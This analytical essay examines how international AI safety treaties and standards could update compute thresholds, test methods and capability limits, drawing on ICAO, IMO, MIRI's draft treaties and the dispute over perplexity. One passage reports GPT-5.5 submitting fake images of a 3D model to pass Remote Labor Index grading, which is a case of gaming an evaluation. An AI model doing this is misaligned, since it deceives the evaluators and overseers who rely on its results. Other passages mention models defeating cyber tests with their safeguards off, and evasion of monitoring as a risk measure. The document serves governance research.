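Two American measures put a single office in charge of updating their thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI let the Secretary of Commerce revise its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. California's Senate Bill 1047, which started from the same figure, would have given a similar power to a state agency, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. One official can update a threshold quickly, but a new president can cancel an executive order just as quickly, as President Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

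### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It can enter into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the organisation. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in mid-2026, but only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU's ratification in May a milestone. That ratification counts towards the five required but not the three from members, because the EU is not a member.

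Under Article 28, any party can propose an amendment, as can the conference of all parties or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member states. The conference gives its opinion on proposals from parties or the Committee, and the Committee decides whether to approve the text. An approved amendment goes to the parties and enters into force on the thirtieth day after all of them have accepted it.

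This is the strictest form of explicit acceptance. If all 21 signatories became parties, a delay in one parliament would stop an amendment that the other 20 had accepted. No amendment met even the two-thirds requirement in the 1960 SOLAS convention.

The Council of Europe has used easier methods in other treaties, letting amendments to technical appendices take effect unless a third of the parties object. It may have chosen unanimity for this convention because Canada, Japan and the United States have signed it but have no seat on the Committee of Ministers. Without a veto at the acceptance stage, they could be bound by a text that other governments had approved.

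The convention also needs amending less often than SOLAS because it contains no compute threshold or test method. Article 16 requires parties to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It calls for testing "where appropriate" before a system's first use, and each party decides in its own law what the tests should be. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. If the Commission changes the Act's threshold, it also changes how the EU carries out the convention, without needing any other party's agreement.

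The disadvantage is that parties may keep their rules current in different ways. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures". The conference of the parties can recommend how to interpret the convention, but a recommendation does not create a common technical standard. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, so it would not cover much of frontier developers' work before a release.

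### Certifying countries through an International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would need to keep common standards up to date. The IAIO would certify countries, not companies or individual models. A country would qualify if its regulation of civilian AI met international minimum standards.

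Trager and colleagues took features from ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The closest parallel with aviation is that the IAIO would check how well a state supervises its AI developers, as ICAO does for airlines, while national regulators would deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues expected this to reassure countries with leading developers, which would not want an international inspectorate to learn their technical secrets. Countries without enough expertise could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

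Governments would enforce the standards by controlling access to their markets, as they do when they restrict foreign airlines or inspect foreign ships. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The IAIO could eventually certify only countries that have such trade laws. Governments normally have to act together to punish a country that breaks a common rule, and each is tempted to leave enforcement to the others. If certification depended on these laws, a government that declined to enforce the rule would risk losing its own certificate.

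Trager and colleagues wanted standards that could adapt quickly, but they left the process for creating them to negotiation. They recommended a global summit to agree on milestones, with the structure of the new system settled within six months of the summit. The board would include technical experts, civil society, states with frontier developers and states without them. A smaller group of countries could also start the system and admit others later.

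The choice of procedure would matter more at the IAIO than it does at ICAO. A state that files a difference with ICAO remains a full member, and its airlines can often keep flying abroad. If an IAIO certificate required compliance with every current standard, a state that declined a new standard could lose its certificate and much of its trade in AI products. A majority could then close markets to the minority by raising the standard. But if states could opt out and keep their certificates, an importer would have to check which standards each certificate covered. The organisation would need to settle this conflict before its members could safely agree to majority voting.

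*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) also considers an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards and might monitor compliance. The paper discusses it alongside separate institutions for scientific assessment, access to AI and safety research.

### Revising thresholds in other treaty proposals

Most proposals for an AI safety treaty rely on a compute threshold, according to Scholefield and colleagues, and many of the people proposing one expect to revise the threshold as training methods improve. Miotti and Wasil, whose treaty would ban dangerous AI, proposed that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler, who studied thresholds in regulation generally, thought revisions might be needed "every couple of months".

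The table compares the thresholds and the arrangements for changing them that Scholefield and colleagues describe.

| Text | Status | Threshold, in training operations | Who revises or reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | European Commission, subject to objection |
| US executive order on AI | Revoked in 2025 | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce |
| California Senate Bill 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 | Government Operations Agency |
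| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Proposal | 10^21 | Meeting of the parties, at least once a year |

The highest figure in the table is 100,000 times the lowest, partly because the figures had different purposes. The American order required companies to report their work, while Miotti and Wasil wanted an international cap. But the gap also suggests that it would be hard to agree on a first number, even before anyone tried to update it.

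Some proposals avoid numerical thresholds. Cass-Beggs and others suggested a framework convention with two levels of risk. Only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" one until adequate controls existed. These terms would not go out of date as a compute threshold does. But somebody would still have to decide when a model exceeded either level, so the power to update the rule would pass to whoever interpreted it.

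*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the general case for a framework convention on AI. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves detailed rules to later protocols. This lets governments begin before they agree on everything, but each protocol is normally a new treaty that binds only the states that join it. If a protocol's rules go out of date quickly, it needs its own fast procedure for updating them. The Montreal Protocol, negotiated under an earlier framework convention on the ozone layer, has an adjustment procedure that has kept its limits current.

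Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal is a "conditional" treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, with audits of the models and of the developers' information security and risk management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

The power to pause would let the institutes respond to a dangerous model without changing the treaty, but it would also make the treaty depend on the quality of their tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating AI models is an immature science, and that small changes to a test's wording can significantly alter a model's score. The UK's institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. A state that objected to a pause could therefore challenge the test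 results much more easily than it could challenge a measurement of a ship's fire pumps.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), puts more weight on existing standards organisations. It proposes regular reviews of AI safety standards, because international negotiations take years while AI models change within months or weeks. It also encourages major economies to recognise one another's test results and certificates in high-risk uses. It cites ICAO and the IMO as examples of harmonised standards with continuous oversight, but warns against simply copying existing institutions.

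### Two draft treaties to prevent superintelligence

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, produced two draft treaties with much more detailed rules for changing thresholds. Both aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "agency draft"), which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; the "coalition draft") would instead rely on a coalition led by the United States and China.

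Both drafts ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require oversight of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some models that existed in 2025 were trained with more compute than the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times.

They also explain why a fixed limit would weaken, citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after two years what had previously taken nine times as many. To hold capability at the original level, the limit would have to fall to about 10^23 by then, and to 10^22, the point at which oversight begins, after a little over four years.

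Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Both drafts therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as the size of training runs, and they allow the limits to be changed if progress continues anyway.

Under each draft treaty, the director-general, who heads the technical body, could immediately change the compute limits, the size of computer clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The drafts differ in who sits on that council and how it votes.

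| | Agency draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| Emergency change to a limit | Director-general, at once, for 30 days | Director-general, at once, for 30 days |
| Keeping the change after 30 days | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority of members present and voting | Every council member must agree |
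| Amending the treaty's articles | No party may object | Consensus of the council |
| A party outside the council | Can block an amendment to the articles but has no direct vote on limits | Can recommend amendments |
| Training runs that need oversight | Go ahead after 30 days if the agency has not replied or asked for more time | Need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |

If researchers found a much more efficient training method and the director-general cut the limit to a fifth of its old level, the lower limit would bind every party at once under either draft. In the agency draft, the council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then votes. Eight members can keep the lower limit if all 15 take part, but a quorum is ten, so as few as six could keep it. The permanent members of the Security Council have no veto, so the majority could keep a limit that the United States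 or China opposed.

In the coalition draft, either of those two countries could reject the lower limit, and the old limit would return after 30 days at the latest. The council would also have to reach consensus to relax a limit. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. But when better methods are making the existing limit less effective, keeping it during a deadlock can also weaken the agreement. The 30-day power only delays this problem, and it is unclear from either draft's article on the director-general whether the same change could be issued again after it lapsed.

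Under the agency draft, a simple majority of the council could raise the compute limit for all training, but exempting one activity, such as medical technology, would need a two-thirds majority. Opponents could therefore block a narrow exemption, and the majority could then raise the general limit instead.

### Where the superintelligence drafts use silence, and why they allow no opt-out

The agency draft uses tacit acceptance, but only for amendments to its articles. A third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment. If the executive council then recommends it, the amendment counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A party that doesn't respond therefore can't delay an amendment, as it can under the Council of Europe convention, but a single rejection blocks it. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same 90-day period for changes to its list of chemicals, but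 it allows a later vote to overcome an objection, which the agency draft does not.

Letting a single party veto changes would suit the draft's founding promises better than its technical limits, and the draft has separate procedures for the two. Changing the purpose of an article or the voting rules requires an amendment. The conference of all parties revises the annexes on the council's recommendation, while the technical body and the council handle thresholds and definitions. ICAO has a similar division between its treaty, its annexes and its technical instructions.

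Under the coalition draft, the council could amend the articles on its own, and the technical body could change detailed definitions and methods unless a council member vetoed the change. Neither would need the other parties' consent, whether silent or explicit. All parties could attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt their recommendations.

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for concentrating power in this way. They argue that an agreement responds faster when fewer governments have to approve a change, and they want decision-making to reflect the power of the United States and China, whose participation they think any AI agreement most needs. Their consensus rule is also partly a safeguard, since they worry that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that burden the public for little benefit. They mention that a later version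 could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's easier procedure for technical changes.

Scher and colleagues bar states from opting out of a new limit because they believe that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. On that view, a single exempt country could defeat the whole agreement. The need for speed explains why their council is small, but not why states can't opt out. ICAO's Council is also small, yet any ICAO member state can file a difference from its standards.

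A dissenting government could then only leave, and both drafts make that difficult. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Objecting to a SOLAS amendment carries a far milder penalty.

These terms make it harder to persuade states to join, especially those with no seat on the council. Scher and colleagues expect most of them to join once they understand the danger, encouraged by offers of security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, pressured by economic sanctions. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and outline a slower path that starts with transparency measures between the United States and China.

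## Whether an opt-out procedure could keep AI safety standards current

An opt-out procedure that works for lifejackets and cockpit recorders could fail for AI in several ways. Its rules might take effect too late, or the country with the most computing power might block them. A state might lose nothing by opting out. Some rules that look technical might also affect which companies and countries gain an advantage.

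### What changes in AI during a 16-month wait

AI systems have recently improved a great deal in less time than an IMO amendment takes to enter into force. The Remote Labor Index measures how many of 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, an AI agent can complete to a standard a paying client would accept. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to that standard in October 2025 and 16.1 percent by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

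Better models explain only part of the rise. By July a second agent criticised each draft and sent it back for correction, and the testers allowed $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for each of the other new models.

Tests of hacking ability went out of date in about eight months. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had for the first time completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had solved the hardest one in every completed run. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

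The table compares waiting times at the three bodies with changes in AI over similar periods. The last two rows are projections from recent trends.

| Procedure | Wait after adoption | Change in AI over a similar period |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO annexes | 8 to 9 months until states should apply the rule | From the first success against a weakly defended network to repeated success against AISI's hardest one |
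| IHR | 12 months, plus the time taken to send notice | Best score on the Remote Labor Index rises from 2.5 to 41.3 percent |
| MARPOL annexes | At least 16 months | Computation needed for a given capability falls by about 77 percent |
| SOLAS technical chapters | At least 18 months | World AI computing capacity grows about sixfold |

If governments adopted a compute threshold of 10^26 operations on 5 December 2026, it could take effect under MARPOL's minimum timetable on 5 April 2028, 16 months later. By Scher and colleagues' figure, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so it would have fallen by a factor of 4.3 (3 to the power of 16/12) by then. A developer could then match a model that took 10^26 operations at adoption with about 2.3 × 10^25, and the rule would not apply. If the draft also circulated for six months before adoption, the factor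 would be 7.5.

More developers could also have the computing power to train such a model by then. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), or 4.9-fold over 16 months. Together, the two trends mean the world's chips could train about 21 times as many models of that capability in April 2028 as at adoption. Growth may be slowing, however. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If total capacity grew at that rate, the multiple would be about 15 instead of 21.

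Governments could allow for the trend by adopting a schedule that divides the threshold by three every year, much as the Net-Zero Framework sets fuel targets year by year. But they would have to forecast the rate correctly. If the required computation only halved each year, the scheduled threshold would be more than three times too low after three years. If it fell to a sixth each year, the threshold would be eight times too high by then.

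Governments would also have to agree on the purpose of the threshold, which a faster amendment procedure wouldn't settle. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26. The threshold has to rise as developers train bigger models if governments want to single out the few largest training runs, but it has to fall as training becomes more efficient if they want to mark a fixed level of danger.

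### What a faster layer would fix

A treaty could require developers above "the current threshold" to test their models and let a council set that threshold, as ICAO leaves the details of dangerous goods to its Technical Instructions. ICAO's 2016 ban on battery cargo took effect 39 days after the Council approved it. In that time, the efficiency trend lowers the computation needed for a given capability by about 11 percent, which is far too little to make a threshold outdated.

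An emergency power could remove even that wait if the emergency change lasted until the permanent one took effect. The 30 days in the superintelligence drafts would be too short if the permanent change took 16 months, because the old limit would apply again for most of that time. A longer emergency period would close the gap but leave a small group in charge for longer.

The best argument for using an opt-out procedure in AI is that the duty to test a dangerous model before release can stay the same for years while a council updates the threshold and the test.

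But much of the delay comes before anyone votes. Experts spent five months building AISI's hardest simulation, and the models solved it the first time they tried, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). If a standard had required developers to show with that simulation that their models could not break into a well-defended network, the standard would have needed replacing almost at once. New tests may also become harder to design. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A fast opt-out procedure is therefore better suited to updating a number that officials can recalculate than to adopting a test that somebody still has to invent.

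### Who could block an AI standard

An AI treaty could copy the IMO's tonnage block by letting states with half of the world's AI computing capacity stop a standard. The United States has acquired 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent of that added in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 10 percent.

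The United States could therefore block any standard on its own, while the other countries' combined 28 percent would be too little to block one. Shipping is less concentrated, with the three largest registries together holding about 45 percent of world tonnage.

If votes were capped so that no state could count for more than a third of the total, the United States would have 14 points instead of 72, China would have 10, and all other states together would have 18. The total would be 42, and it would take 21 points to block a standard. The United States and China could block one together with 24 points, but neither could do so alone. The table compares this with equal votes in a treaty of 193 parties.

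| Rule for blocking | United States alone | China alone | United States and China | Everyone except the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of computing capacity | Yes, 72% | No, 10% | Yes, 82% | No, 28% |
| Half of computing capacity, with a cap of one third per state | No, 33% | No, 24% | Yes, 57% | Yes, 67% |
| One third of states (65) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Majority of states (97) | No | No | No | Yes |

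There is a good argument for giving weight to computing capacity. A standard that the United States rejected would miss most of the world's AI hardware, and it is better to learn of the rejection before the standard enters into force. If every state had one vote, 129 governments could adopt a rule for developers that none of them hosts, and 65 could block a rule that every country with such developers wanted.

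However, unsafe AI can harm people anywhere, and most countries have almost no computing capacity for a test to count. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that only 30 countries hosted public cloud regions with GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. If the test didn't cap any one country's share, the country that a safety standard would constrain most could also veto it.

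The result also depends on what officials count. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. The 2024 study found 49 GPU cloud regions in the United States and China combined and 52 in the rest of the world, so a count of regions would put the two countries together just short of half.

Counting computing power could be difficult. Epoch AI used customs records, since companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Inspecting large sites would cover much less, because the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres hold only about 27 percent of deployed computing power, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Governments would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre abroad counts for the United States or for the host country. Counting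 by location could encourage registry shopping, which already happens in shipping.

### What a state would lose by opting out

A ship that breaks IMO rules eventually has to enter a port. AI developers similarly depend on other countries for chips, cloud services and customers, and governments could restrict any of these to penalise a state that stayed out.

Access to chips seems most like access to ports, because a few countries control the supply. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that did not take part. Losing access to chips would be serious for a country without its own chip industry.

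The penalty is much weaker against China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so China would lose little more by rejecting a standard. The threat would work only if accepting the standard gave China access to better chips, and the US government would have to relax its controls to allow that. Some restricted chips also get past the existing controls. By December 2025, according to Gomes, US prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

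The United States is harder still to penalise, because it has most of the computing capacity and strongly influences who else gets chips. Other governments could close their markets to its companies. The EU already has a version of this power, since the AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models there. But the threat of losing market access would have little effect on models that a company uses only internally or builds for its own government.

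Losing cloud services would hurt most of the countries that have no GPU regions, but they are also the least able to train a frontier model. They could partly replace the lost services with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards smuggled chips and providers outside the rules.

Enforcement also requires checking who is complying. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on companies' own figures for training computation. Cloud billing records and power use can already reveal large computing jobs, and software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. Chips that count their own operations would be more reliable, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.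 By then chip production may be less concentrated, and withholding chips may no longer work.

Training may also need fewer chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that Anthropic's figures on its 2026 models were bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figures covered only most of Anthropic's models, so the largest could have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov added that the effect on agreements depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require, which Anthropic's statement did not reveal.

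A strict penalty can also discourage governments from joining. Hatz recounts an analysis of the 1946 Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If the United States could enforce a standard by withholding chips, but nobody could enforce it against the United States, the standard would invite the same complaint.

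### Why one exempt country can matter more

When a country files a difference from an aviation standard, most of the added risk falls on people who fly on its airlines or through its airspace. Other countries can turn its aircraft away, but they have no comparable border control against an AI system that attacks computers over the internet, or against a model that someone has copied and published.

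The effect of an opt-out depends on how the risk is spread among developers. If ten developers each had a 1 percent chance a year of releasing a model that caused a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.6 percent a year. A standard might cut the risk to 0.1 percent for nine of them while the government of the tenth opted out. The chance of at least one disaster would then fall to 1.9 percent, and the exempt developer would account for more than half of it.

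In this example, the standard removes about four fifths of the risk despite the opt-out, so it's worth having. The benefit shrinks if developers move their riskiest work to the exempt country. And if nobody could recover from the disaster, as Scher and colleagues fear, even 1.9 percent a year may be far too high.

Opt-outs are therefore easier to justify for rules against common, limited harms than for rules against rare catastrophes. If a country opts out of a shared format for test results, the results become harder to compare, but a country that opts out of a ban on a particular type of model can defeat the ban.

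### Which AI standards are technical

The procedures in aviation, shipping and health worked best when governments agreed on a rule's purpose and on who should pay. How much governments agree on these points varies widely from one AI standard to another.

| Standard | What experts can settle | What governments and companies would fight over | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | How to run and grade a test | Which models pass, and who gets access to them | Tacit acceptance, with a fast layer for new tests |
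| Incident reports | Definitions, forms and deadlines | Trade secrets, liability and blame | Tacit acceptance, with protection for confidential information |
| Security measures | How to protect a model from theft | Cost, and inspectors' access to sensitive systems | Tacit acceptance, with extra time for weaker states |
| Capability limits | How to measure a model | Who has to stop, and for how long | Ratification of the limit itself |

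Test methods are the part of AI safety standards most like aviation standards, and the Remote Labor Index shows why common methods would help. The Remote Labor Index tried replacing human graders with AI graders calibrated on older models, but the AI graders overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model. A standard could require human graders and fix the budget for each test, but it couldn't guarantee access to the models being tested. US export controls interrupted the July evaluation of Claude Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects.

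A reporting standard can look technical and still meet resistance when companies have to publish the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three quantities that companies could report: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These could become standard reporting forms fairly easily. But when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

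A treaty could follow that example by letting an inspector see confidential evidence and publish only the conclusions. Governments would have to trust the inspector as well as each other's companies. Fear of the consequences could also be an obstacle, as it was for countries deciding whether to report outbreaks after South Africa's experience with Omicron.

States have a common interest in preventing the theft of dangerous models, which favours shared security standards, but compliance is difficult to check. Hatz describes Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A government might accept a rule on storing model files but refuse to let foreign inspectors see how its companies apply it.

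Capability limits have the most effect on who gains and who loses, since they determine who may build the most powerful systems. A limit just above the current leader's best model would let its rivals catch up, while one that allowed only the leader to continue would make its advantage permanent.

### The dispute over perplexity

Companies have begun arguing about how to measure such a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements even though they would help competitors see where the company stood.

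Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that is always certain and correct has a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Lower is better for both. They measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

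A week later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The post suggested perplexity as a shared measure. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

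Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects more efficient training. A better training method can lower a model's perplexity without more computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR employee who thought it much better than compute alone.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems or writing working code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan also argued that developers could shift a model's loss by changing how they trained or evaluated it, and that a limit would push them towards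 more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

The figures reported by oaoage show how badly a loss limit could go wrong.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by more than 15 points. Each company also measures loss on its own computer code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. A common limit would need a common test text, which developers would have to keep out of their training data.

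Other measures have problems too. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a temperature scale does, so a gain of ten points may mean different things at different levels. This is a serious objection to planning regular steps between limits. A single limit only has to separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 suggests that loss can fail even at that.

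Kaplan favours combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination is harder to game, but someone has to decide how to weight the measures. A limit on loss would first restrict companies with strong pretraining, while a limit on problem-solving scores would first restrict those that rely on reinforcement learning. The choice of measure therefore affects who has to stop, even if experts debate it in good faith. OpenAI said that pausing work on its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost", so companies have good reason to care which measure is chosen.

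An international council that adopted a capability measure by majority vote would probably face the kind of fight that delayed the Net-Zero Framework. It could update the measure quickly only if its members had already agreed on what to limit and why.

### A sample clause

The following clause combines the parts of existing procedures that seem most likely to work for AI.

1. The conference of the parties may adopt or amend standards on testing, incident reports and security by two thirds of the parties present and voting. A standard enters into force six months after the secretariat notifies the parties, unless one third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's AI computing capacity, object within four months. In this calculation no party counts for more than one third of the total capacity.
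2. A party that cannot apply a standard may file a difference at any time, with reasons. The difference lapses after two years unless the party renews it. Other parties may refuse to recognise its certificates on the matters the difference covers.
3. A technical council may change thresholds, test versions and report forms under these standards by a two-thirds majority on 30 days' notice. A majority of all parties may reverse the change.
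4. If waiting would create a serious risk, the council may make a change under paragraph 3 effective at once for up to six months. Only the conference may extend it.
5. A limit on training or releasing AI systems binds only the parties that ratify it. The conference may then change the limit's numerical value under paragraph 1, and the council may do so temporarily under paragraph 4. These changes bind every party to the limit, and none may file a difference.

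Paragraph 1 gives governments only four months to object, but under paragraph 2 those that need longer could file a difference late. A government still waiting for its parliament would then not have to reject the standard. Seven states in that position had to reject the 2024 health amendments. The two-year expiry would prompt the government to look at the standard again.

Paragraph 5 uses the same compromise as the Montreal Protocol. It lets a government consider a major restriction before accepting it, but prevents any one party from opting out when the others tighten a numerical limit.

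The clause is weakest at ratification. The countries whose participation matters most are also best able to develop AI without foreign chips or markets, so the other parties have little leverage over them. If the United States did not ratify a limit, the limit would leave out about 72 percent of the computing power acquired since 2022. China would then have less reason to accept it, and if China also stayed out, an emergency power to change the limit overnight would not apply to either country.
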